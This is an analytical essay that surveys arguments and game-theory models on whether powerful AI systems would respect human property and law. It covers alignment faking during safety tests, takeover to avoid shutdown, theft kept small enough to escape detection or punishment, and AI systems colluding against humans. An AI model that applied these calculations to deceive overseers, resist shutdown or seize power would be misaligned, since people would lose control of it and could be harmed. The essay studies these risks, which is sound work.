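Nobody has ever held power that was both absolute and secure, so the dispute rests on extrapolation from people who had much less. Experiments and history can partly answer the separate question of what ordinary power does to the people who hold it. For AI systems, a lot depends on whether they place any weight on people's welfare. Someone with £30,000 who gives a thousandth of her wealth to strangers gives £30, but if she owned a galaxy, the same fraction would make everyone on Earth rich. A system that places no weight on people's welfare would give them nothing, however rich and secure it became.

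### Byrnes's middle position

Byrnes agrees with the optimists about people but with the pessimists about AI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces human restraint largely to Approval Reward, the inborn pleasure of being well thought of. This pleasure is strongest when we and another person are paying attention to each other, but an imagined observer can also trigger it, so people take pride in keeping a norm even when nobody is watching.

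His imagined observer resembles Smith's spectator, but it is not impartial. It reflects the people someone likes and admires, so its standards can be bad. A person whose friends admire cruelty might feel proud of being cruel. One reader who commented on the essay reported replacing his imagined audience with a fictional character. He wrote that he had been extremely selfless and now felt proud of doing things that benefited himself. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that people can change this kind of conscience by choosing whom to please.

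Byrnes's account is a problem for the view that only equals impose restraint, because enforcement takes effort and somebody has to want to do it. A man who installs a burglar alarm has to trust the alarm company. If he relies on its reputation, he has to trust whoever vouches for it, and so on through the police, the courts and the soldiers who guard the weapons. Byrnes argues that no system of checks and balances would hold up if all these people were merely looking for a chance to cheat. He thinks such systems work because most people, at a rough guess 99 per cent, are intrinsically motivated to follow norms and will spend their own resources on punishing the rest. He also points to failed attempts to create good government by giving a deeply corrupt society a new constitution.

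If Byrnes is right, peers restrain people largely because the peers have internalised norms themselves. That would undermine the claim that external enforcement is the main restraint on people, and so weaken the argument from equals as an account of human behaviour. It would not show that AI systems will have a similar motive.

Byrnes expects that by default they will not. He argues that ordinary rewards teach something different. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, he thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following rules, and would have no objection to breaking them unseen. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, including those nobody else can observe. Even if programmers learned to copy it, an AI system would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Byrnes is strongly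 concerned that it would not work in a very powerful system, though he has no proof.

### Whether models have absorbed human norms from text

The obvious counterclaim is Amodei's, that language models already acquire humanlike motives from human writing. Byrnes accepts much of this. He says in his 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a system which learns by imitating people is not ruthless by default, since most of the people it imitates are not ruthless. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

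Byrnes answers that imitation cannot take a system far enough. To invent whole new sciences, a system would need a way to find actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two ways succeed in practice. It can copy skilled humans, or it can search for whatever actions achieve its goal. He thinks the second method is ruthless by default because the search will exploit any gap in the goal. A system whose goal is to make a person happy may drug him by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes expects that either language models will keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, so another kind of AI will get there first, or developers will rebuild them around this kind of search. In both cases he expects the result to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

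A reader who replied to the essay thought it overlooked the most promising possibility, which is that developers might add reward-based training to a model that had already learned from people and produce a system that plans effectively towards humanlike goals. The reader's example was people, who pursue distant aims and invent new things without most of them becoming ruthless. The reader also pointed out that reward-based training is already a growing part of building language models, which casts doubt on Byrnes's claim that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation.

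Byrnes responded by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that to make scientific progress there, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by what those ideas achieved, and that what they had originally learned from human writing would matter less and less. The reader replied that humans in the same position would make progress without losing their social instincts, so the question is whether imitation can pass on those instincts along with everything else. Neither has evidence from a system that has done anything like this. The reader also thought that developers would probably produce ruthless systems by accident unless they knew exactly what they were doing.

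In a 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes wrote that an AI system could be capable enough to invent technology and improve itself while keeping a stable preference for respecting norms, and he gave humans as an example. He was more worried about competition. A ruthless system can keep its word for as long as a good reputation is useful, just as a principled one does, but it can also seize power when it is safe to do so. Very few people will act sincerely for years and then turn on their allies the moment circumstances change, and the few who might do so are usually too impatient. Byrnes saw no reason to count on the same impatience in AI systems. A developer who gave one system a conscience would therefore still have to worry about rival systems that lacked one.

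## The view that AI systems will also answer to others

People who hold the third view expect AI systems to face enforcement too, so they do not need to settle whether fear or conscience keeps humans in check. Developers already retrain models that misbehave, restrict what they can do and withdraw them from use, and in 2026 some paused training after incidents involving their own models. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI system is legally its owner's property, so the owner may limit, alter or delete it at will. If the system resisted, the authorities would almost certainly help the owner. They judged that people could still reliably control the AI systems of the day, noting that GPT-4, for example, could not stop its developer, OpenAI, from turning it off.

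A shopkeeper fined by a court for short-changing a customer by £5 may still want to keep the money, but she gives the right change because she remembers the fine. When a developer retrains a model, by contrast, the retraining changes what the model tends to do, and withdrawing the model removes it from use. These measures can protect the public even from a model that no threat could deter, either because it does not foresee them or because it has no reason to avoid them.

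A model that foresees retraining may respond by hiding its goals. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a misaligned version of its model Claude, to see whether it would hide its goal during safety tests. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed them all. Because Anthropic made the model misaligned on purpose, the experiment is poor evidence about how ordinary models behave, but it does show that a model can treat a coming test as a reason to hide its goals.

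Threats also deter less when the offender expects to suffer anyway. Suppose an AI system expects a 90 per cent chance of replacement if it behaves and a 95 per cent chance if it misbehaves. Misbehaving adds only five percentage points to the risk, so the threat is weak even if replacement is the worst thing that could happen to the system. Salib and Goldstein think owners will want to replace even mildly misaligned systems, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80 per cent. The more readily developers replace their models, the less the threat of replacement deters misbehaviour. A better deterrent would give a system something it keeps by behaving well.

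### Law that everyone has reason to keep

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among robots to moving abroad. Someone choosing a new country would want people to trade with and a law that stopped them from robbing her. She would not look for a stupid and sickly population, and would hardly bother with surveys of its values. Hanson thinks humans should want the same from robots. While robots are about as capable as we are, we should want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once they far surpass us, we will be like pensioners abroad, with few skills to sell but some savings, and we will mainly need them to respect our property. He thinks this could work for a long time if robots apply the same law to us as to each other.

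*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why robots might keep such a law even if they didn't care about humans at all. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A robot that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit allies who together held most of the power, and any of them might report it. Success would also set a precedent, and the robots that joined in might be the next victims. Suppose a robot owns £20 million and would get £1 million as its share of the humans' property. If the robbery raises the chance that others will later take everything it owns by more than five percentage points, the robot loses on average. Humans would have no power of their own in this world, but the robots would still be near-equals, and humans would benefit from the rule that protected the robots from each other.

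This protection could fail if there were an obvious line between humans and robots. Each robot could then guess that the others would join in robbing humans, without taking the risk of asking them. Robbing humans would also give robots little evidence about which of them might be next, so the added risk in the example could fall from five points to almost nothing, and the robots would gain from the robbery. The essay therefore recommends against separate legal systems for humans and robots, and suggests that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would make us safer by blurring the line.

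Powerful groups have often followed the law among themselves while denying its protection to others. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which extorted money from wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything its victims owned. This hurt Portuguese trade in general, because foreigners could not recover loans to merchants the Inquisition had imprisoned and so became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The Inquisition continued because the people who profited from the seizures did not bear most of the losses. AI systems might likewise rob humans even if doing so made AI systems as a whole poorer.

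A commenter on Hanson's post doubted that law alone would be enough. Fair markets, the commenter wrote, appeared only when something stopped elites from cheating, so any law that protected humans would need effective ways to prevent centralised power. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* argues that trade is a poor substitute for shared values. Someone who trades with the world economy gets what she can pay for, but she would get far more if the whole economy wanted above all to please her. This is a good reason to prefer an AI system that shares our values if somebody can build one, though law would matter most if nobody can.

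### Legal freedoms for many different systems

Some people in online debates about AI risk think AI systems will live under shared norms much as people do. They expect competing developers to produce many systems with different goals, and they doubt that one would dominate the rest. Wealth, revenue and power are very unequally distributed, but a single person, company or nation rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. They also doubt that copies of one model would automatically act together. On this view, AI systems would compromise and trade under laws descended from ours, and humans might keep much of their property after losing most of their influence. One proponent guessed that the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years was about 10 per cent.

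These writers want governments to let AI systems own property and trade, but not steal or kill. They imagine a system of roughly human ability that cares only about making paperclips. If it may not own anything, it has a motive to get paperclips secretly. If it can earn money and buy them openly, theft or fraud would put its income at risk, and it could buy none if people shut it down. They argue that human respect for contracts has a similar history, in which societies adopted contracts because they worked and people later came to care about keeping them.

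Proponents concede that this would not deter a system whose goal is to violate the norm itself. A system that values stealing for its own sake, for example, would not be satisfied by a chance to earn the same things honestly. Proponents think few systems would have such a goal, and most could get what they wanted through trade.

Critics reply that systems with ordinary goals can also gain from breaking the law. They imagine an AI system that cannot fall ill and would profit if a pandemic killed the humans who were mismanaging their side of a contract. If secretly releasing a pathogen gives the system a 60 per cent chance of doubling its wealth and a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, it will end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. A cautious system would turn down the gamble, but the risk of losing its property would not deter a system that cared only about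 the average.

Proponents answer that in the short run, humans would still control much of the physical world, and the survivors of a pandemic would retaliate. In the long run, they argue, humans would be easier to harm but would also matter less, so AI systems would have little reason to harm them. They compare this to the position of hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today. But people also kill wild animals by clearing forests, even though they don't regard the animals as a threat. Proponents respond that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate, make agreements and organise. They add that AI systems might want a norm against harming less capable agents, because every system may one day face more capable successors.

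Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) gives some support to this last idea. He argues that AI systems would have much the same reason to fear a more capable AI as humans do. In his example, a system that makes paperclips builds a more powerful one to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. Even an improved copy could be a rival if each system got credit only for the paperclips it made itself. If Salib is right, AI systems may well want protection from their successors, but they might prefer a rule that protects outdated AI systems and not humans.

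### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that contract and property rights for AI systems would make humans safer. They consider systems of moderate power, which could do humans great harm but could not be sure of winning a war. They treat humans as one player and AI systems as the other. Each player can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining a misaligned system counts as a human attack, because it stops the system from pursuing its goal. The payoffs under present law are as follows.

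| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI systems, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. If humans attack, the systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on assuming that striking first is worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

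They first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make the systems work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. Suppose this leaves the systems 1,500 out of the 5,000 that humans would otherwise have taken. The systems now prefer obeying to a war, which would give them only 1,000. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. But the arrangement is impossible if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, because the systems need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, which adds up to more than 4,000. AI systems would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans could always gain by breaking it.

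Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. Without a court, whoever received the goods first would do better by giving nothing in return. With an enforceable contract, both sides deliver, and in the model each gains 3 per exchange. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. But they could make many small contracts that courts can enforce. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, just more than it could have got by attacking.

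Trade does not make peace certain, however. As Salib and Goldstein recognise, a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. Their payoffs show how much trust each side needs if both must decide at the start whether to attack or to trade throughout. If trade will eventually bring 5,001, a side should choose it only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will do the same. If trade will bring 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would itself help to build trust, by showing AI systems that humans intended to cooperate.

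The model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the players are very patient. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next exchange counts compared with this one. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) today. If *d* is 0.999, the series is worth 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better however long trade would last. Trading is better only when *d* is above 0.9994. Two sides that traded thousands of times a day might easily meet this condition, since so little time would pass between exchanges, but two sides that traded once a year probably would not.

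Another simplification is that an attacker gets 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned from trade. A real attacker could probably keep some of its earlier profits. Even after a million exchanges, its choice would therefore depend on whether future trade was worth more than an attack. The rights would protect humans only as long as AI systems expected humans to have something worth buying.

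Salib and Goldstein think this could be a long time, because of what economists call comparative advantage. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. An AI system that was better than humans at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers, and use its own scarce computing time for something it valued more.

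This argument works only if humans do not use up whatever the system is short of. Humans do not need computer chips to live, so a system short of chips might employ humans. But humans do need energy, so a system short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let them starve, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They also accept that their argument fails for a system that needed nothing from humans and was so powerful that it could defeat them with almost no loss to itself.

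Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies also shared a human nature, and neither study involved a group that could have wiped out the other with little loss to itself.

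The proposal addresses the problem of how to threaten a system that already expects the worst. A system with a bank account can be fined, so it can lose some of its property without losing everything. Salib and Goldstein suggest that courts should enforce an AI system's contracts only while it refrains from using its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. A system could still use its property to buy weapons or influence. They reply that even a system able to win a war would avoid one if it expected to gain more from trade.

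### Several rival superintelligences

Law among AI systems requires several of them to have comparable power. In their 2023 draft *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single system defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values. These allies could speak up for humans, who might also join coalitions with other systems, as small states do in international politics.

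Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this judgement tentative. Rival superintelligences might fight for a long time, and humans could die even if none of the systems was trying to kill them. If such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single system. The comparison also assumes that the systems' values vary independently. If most developers used the same flawed training method, nearly all of the systems might turn out badly together, so that even a group of ten might not include a friendly one.

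Only one powerful AI system might survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first system to become powerful tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. In the simplest version, the attack succeeds if it is ready before the second system's defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. A rival that starts 15 days late is ready on day 25 and survives, but one that starts 60 days late does not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that someone who expected the second system to start months late, but attacks and defences to take only days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. They give this as an example of how to use the model, not as a forecast.

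Yudkowsky objects that rival superintelligences would cooperate with each other too well. He expects them to read one another's code, work out what each could win in a fight, and agree on a shared goal that gives every system at least that much. They might keep one another in check while they negotiated, but afterwards humans would face what amounted to a single government that had little need for humans. The checks in the US constitution work partly because politicians find it hard to collude. Salib cites game theory research that gives some support to the objection, because it suggests that AI systems could overcome conflicts between individual and collective interests more easily than people can. He uses this to argue that they could jointly refuse to improve themselves, but the same ability would help them act together against humans.

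One writer thought the truth lay somewhere between this objection and the Foresight Institute's hopes. Evolution favoured people who were good at understanding other people, whereas developers are likely to emphasise this skill less in AI systems. Systems of roughly human intelligence would therefore probably not merge their goals at once, and humans might have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into any agreement the systems eventually reached. The writer could not say how long this period would last or how much humans would gain from it. He observed that cats have done remarkably well at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but that people also agree to have cats neutered, in conversations cats cannot join.

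## Can a weaker party restrain a much stronger one?

A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains once and may lose that customer's business for years. Game theorists model this kind of choice as a repeated game, in which the same parties meet again and again. The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish parties who play only one round will cheat each other, but if they expect to keep meeting, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats.

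The threat works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, cheating has no later consequences, so both parties would cheat. A threat to stop cooperating would then mean nothing in the round before, so both would cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In theory, an AI system that knew exactly when it would stop needing people would have no reason to cooperate even now.

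### When a threat works

Suppose the stronger party gets *R* in each round when it cooperates, *T* in a round when it cheats, and *P* in each round while others punish it. Let *d* be its discount factor and *q* the chance that others detect the cheating. Assume that once they detect it, they punish the stronger party forever.

Cheating once brings an extra *T* − *R* now. If others detect it, the cheat loses *R* − *P* in every later round. The first of these losses counts for *d*(*R* − *P*) today, the next for *d*²(*R* − *P*), and the whole series adds up to *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay if *q* times this sum is at least as large as the gain, which means that

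*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) / (*d*(*R* − *P*)).

This is the shopkeeper's calculation again, with the future losses stated explicitly. The same condition applies to a party that plans to cheat in every round until somebody notices.

Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *d* is 0.9, so that cheating gains 2.

| Payoff while punished (*P*) | Total loss if caught | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 11% |
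| 2 | 9 | 22% |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, the party would lose less from all future punishment than it gains by cheating today, so it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. More patience could change this. If *d* were 0.95, the loss would be 3.8, and a 53 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But if *P* were 3, it would lose nothing from punishment, however patient it was.

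### What power changes

A party that grows stronger usually needs less from others and can better withstand their attacks, so *P* rises. It may also get better at hiding what it does, so *q* falls. Together, these changes can end cooperation even when neither would alone. Suppose a system starts with *P* at 1 and a 30 per cent chance of detection. It cooperates, because with *P* at 1 cooperation requires only an 11 per cent chance. If only *P* rises, to 2, the required chance rises to 22 per cent and the system still cooperates. If only the detection chance falls, to 15 per cent, it also cooperates, because 15 is more than 11. If both happen, it cheats, because 15 is less than 22. Power may also raise *T*, since a stronger party can take more at once.

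A stronger party has more to lose from cheating when its weaker partners act together. Suppose it has ten partners, and each one that refuses to deal with it lowers its payoff by 0.2 per round. If it cheats one partner and only that partner refuses, *P* is 2.8 and the threat is useless. If five refuse, *P* is 2, and if all ten refuse, it is 1. Partners who share information are also harder to fool. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing the fraud, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 40 per cent. The stronger party could safely cheat any of them if they acted alone, but not if they act together, which is a numerical version of Hobbes's point about alliances. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast explained medieval merchant guilds this way in 1994, arguing that a ruler could ignore one angry foreign merchant but would be hurt by a boycott by all of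 them.

Boycotts are hard to maintain because each partner would rather keep trading and let the others bear the cost. The strong party can exploit this by offering a good deal to the first partner that leaves the boycott. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, borrows a similar example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him together, but nobody wants to be among the first six, so they will fail if they cannot coordinate. Goldstein casts AI systems as the mob and wants to keep them from coordinating, but humans facing a stronger AI system would have the same difficulty coordinating against it.

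### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks how much leverage humans can lose before an AI system has no reason to spare them. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He then takes away human advantages one after another.

| What people can still do | The AI's payoffs, highest first | What the AI does |
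|---|---|---|
| Punish it | Unpunished theft; trade; punished theft | Trades, if it believes the threat |
| Flee to a rival AI | Theft; skimming; what it gets after people flee; trade | Skims, if patient |
| Produce less after a theft | Theft; taxation; what it gets after output falls; trade | Taxes, if patient |
| Refuse to produce a surplus until it pays | Stealing a surplus; trade; ignoring people; stealing from people at subsistence | Pays in advance, if patient |

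In the first case, a government can fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI will trade rather than steal if it expects punishment, but punishing it also harms people. If a theft does people 5 units of harm and punishing it would do them 8, they are better off letting it go, and the AI knows this. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing in amounts too small to be worth punishing. People might punish even these thefts to discourage later ones, but Thompson's game can't show whether that would work because it has only one round.

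In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. If it steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival. It can instead skim, taking little enough that they stay. Suppose it gets 10 in a round by stealing, 6 by skimming, and 2 in each round after people have moved production away. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, skimming forever is worth 60 today and stealing is worth 28. In general, the AI skims if *d* is at least the one-round gain from stealing rather than skimming, divided by the difference between the payoff from stealing and the payoff in each later round. Here that threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5.

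The threat of leaving protects skills and movable equipment much better than land or ore, which people cannot take with them. The threat also depends on competition between the rivals. If they agreed that each would rob any newcomers, people would gain nothing by leaving.

Thompson's third AI has no rivals, and people cannot leave. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles in a territory and rules it has reason to tax it moderately, because he will also collect next year's taxes. If the AI takes everything, people have less reason to produce, and it has less to take later. The calculation is the same as for skimming. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. It might promise fixed taxes and fair procedures to encourage people to produce more.

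This restraint could be very unpleasant to live under. Thompson says the same reasoning covers slavery, where the AI is a rational slave-owner and provides food, medical care and education as far as they increase output. Because he treats humanity as a single producer, he does not ask what happens to people who produce nothing. A patient owner would have reason to look after a good miner and educate a child who might become one, but not to support a miner who could never work again.

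In the last case the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. It would steal any surplus, so people grow and mine only enough to live on, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the AI would get 5 from trade and 3 from ignoring people and spending its effort elsewhere, it pays as long as it values later goods at 60 per cent or more of what they would be worth to it now. Thompson calls this the bleakest case, yet people who are paid in advance do better than those who pay taxes to a monopolist. But if the AI is too impatient to pay, it ignores people and they stay at subsistence.

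The threat to produce nothing protects only future output, not the mines, farms, power stations and warehouses that already exist. It also works only if everyone carries it out, since any town that built up a surplus would be worth robbing.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people cannot credibly punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that the AI does not care about the future. The first two conditions are likely to occur together, because an AI that could defeat any government could probably also stop people leaving. If each condition had an even chance, treating all three as independent would put the worst outcome at one in eight, which is probably too low. If the first two conditions held, human safety would depend mainly on how much the AI cared about the future and on whether it still wanted what people make.

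### Patience in an AI that people can still shut down

Patience makes Thompson's monopolist gentler because it already rules and has nothing to fear. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that humans might still shut down. Each round, the AI earns one unit of reward and faces a fixed chance of shutdown. It can also give up some reward once to take over, after which nobody can shut it down.

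With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per round, obeying is worth about 50 units to the AI. Taking over is worth 99 units minus any losses from the takeover, so the AI gains by taking over if those losses are below about 49 units. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, that threshold falls to 3.7 units. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would not take over even if there were no such losses, because it gives too little weight to the future it would secure.

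Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and the result depends heavily on this. If failure meant losing everything, the patient AI in the first example would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success even if the attempt had no other downside. He also leaves out anything the AI would lose by no longer having people to trade with. Both simplifications exaggerate the danger from a moderately powerful system, but they matter less as a system grows stronger and needs people less.

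So patience can make an AI safer for people when it already rules them, but more dangerous when they can still switch it off. This complicates a proposal to build systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that the proposal could backfire, because such a system, if powerful, would steal everything at once. Developers who were confident of keeping control might still prefer a system like this, but those who expected to lose control would want a patient one.

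Saklakov also argues that if people know an AI would lose nothing by taking over, they have reason to shut it down first, so peace is not stable. His solution is an AI that would hate to harm or overthrow people. He models this aversion as an extremely large loss to the AI from taking over. It is like the shopkeeper's conscience, but made so strong that no gain could outweigh it.

### Whether the AI would need what people produce

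All four of Thompson's cases assume that the AI wants something people make. He defends this in a footnote with the comparative advantage argument that Salib and Goldstein also use. On this argument, even if the AI were better at mining zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power. It is uncertain how long people would have something to offer. One of their remaining jobs is to check AI work, because unchecked mistakes can create legal liability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes checking that relies on physical experience among people's remaining advantages, but describes the areas where they keep an advantage as shrinking.

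As long as people and AI systems need each other, that need can restrain the systems even if nobody punishes them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the problem. If agents across the economy divert computing power to chasing scores, firms get less useful work from them and want fewer employees. Wages fall, and cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. An agent that cares about profit then has more reason to do useful work.

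Pinter finds that shared danger can weaken this effect. If diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys income but leaves the agents' scores untouched, honest work becomes less attractive to them and diversion can increase. The same economy may then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied a low level for now, but these guesses are weak evidence. In any case, the wage effect depends on human labour and AI work making each other more productive.

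*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that if AI could do every essential job by itself, human labour's share of income would fall towards zero, and nearly all income would go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. If AI systems controlled their own earnings but respected human property, a human economy and an AI economy might grow side by side, with the human one becoming a shrinking part of the total.

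Such a decline would weaken people's threat to stop cooperating. In the worked example, suppose people provide some share of the AI's income of 3 and can punish it only by withholding that share. Once the share falls below about 7 per cent, the AI gains by cheating them even if they always notice. People might still own a great deal, but their ownership would depend on the AI's willingness to respect it.

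Thompson says an AI that did not rely on human inputs would have little reason to steal. It might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution, and he suggests they could pay it to stop. But it is unclear what they could pay with if the AI wanted nothing they had. An AI that did not need human work might still want the land people live on and the energy they use. Growiec and colleagues mention a possible conflict over energy, land and minerals, but they assume in the rest of their analysis that people avoid an AI takeover.

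Comparative advantage does not remove this danger, as Salib and Goldstein accept. Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds people whose work is worth £5,000 a year to an AI, while solar panels there would earn it £20,000. The AI does best to trade with the people as long as they keep the farm, but if it can easily take the farm, it does better to take it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives a related reason to worry even if nobody steals anything. In the long run, land and energy are likely to limit production because investment cannot create more of them, and he thinks it highly plausible that human wages will then fall below what people need to live.

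*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith, is more hopeful. Smith thinks people could keep good jobs if something limited the total amount of AI without limiting humans, such as a shortage of computing power or a restriction on the land and energy that data centres may use. Such a restriction could work well while governments could enforce it, but an AI that they could not punish would follow it, like any other rule, only if it wanted to.

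MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputes the hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more to offer. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the light if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. The comparison shows that the AI would need some reason to spare the Earth beyond how little it would give up. But Arnault would probably spend $77 to avoid killing someone, so an AI with even a little concern for people might leave the gap.

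Whether an AI would take resources it could use therefore depends partly on what else it values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk often move too quickly from the claim that resources would help an AI to the claim that it would seize them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, one would have to show that it cared little enough about the consequences to accept them.

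Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that a model can recognise the problem, but a verbal answer is poor evidence of what a much more powerful system would do. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a criticism of the usual reasoning than as a reason to expect restraint. Thompson's AI gives no weight to human welfare, so it would have nothing like Thorstad's scruples about the bank.

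### Bargaining while power is shifting

Goldstein's own model is about AI systems with roughly human-level power, for which war would be a gamble. Following the political scientist James Fearon, he imagines two sides dividing a pot of resources. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole pot, but fighting destroys part of it. If war would destroy 20 per cent, a side with an even chance of winning can expect 40 per cent of the original pot from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 per cent is therefore better for both than war.

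Even a weak side can get something from this bargain. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, it can expect 8 per cent from a war, while the stronger side can expect 72. Both should prefer peace to war if the weaker side gets between 8 and 28 per cent. The share the weaker side can insist on approaches zero as its chance of winning and the damage it can do approach zero. Goldstein says that such models do not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, and for the same reason he leaves out AI systems far stronger than humans.

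A bargain also requires the two sides to have similar views of who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each will demand at least 56 per cent of the pot, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects this to be a serious problem between humans and AI systems. Nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. The sides have never fought, their weapons would affect each other in unfamiliar ways, and they might interpret the same evidence differently. He adds that many people may doubt that an AI could be a real opponent, and so overestimate their own chances. Either side might also bluff, and the other would find it hard to tell.

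Even if both sides agree about the present, they may not be able to trust each other later. Suppose humans and an AI will divide a pot of 100 this year and another next year. A war this year would destroy 20 from each pot, and the winner would take what was left of both. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but expect only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 144 to them on average. If they keep the peace, the AI could offer them the whole of this year's pot. But next year it could expect 72 from a war, so it would leave them at most 28. Humans would then get at most 128 in total, so they do better to attack now. The AI would gain by promising them more next year, but once it had grown stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

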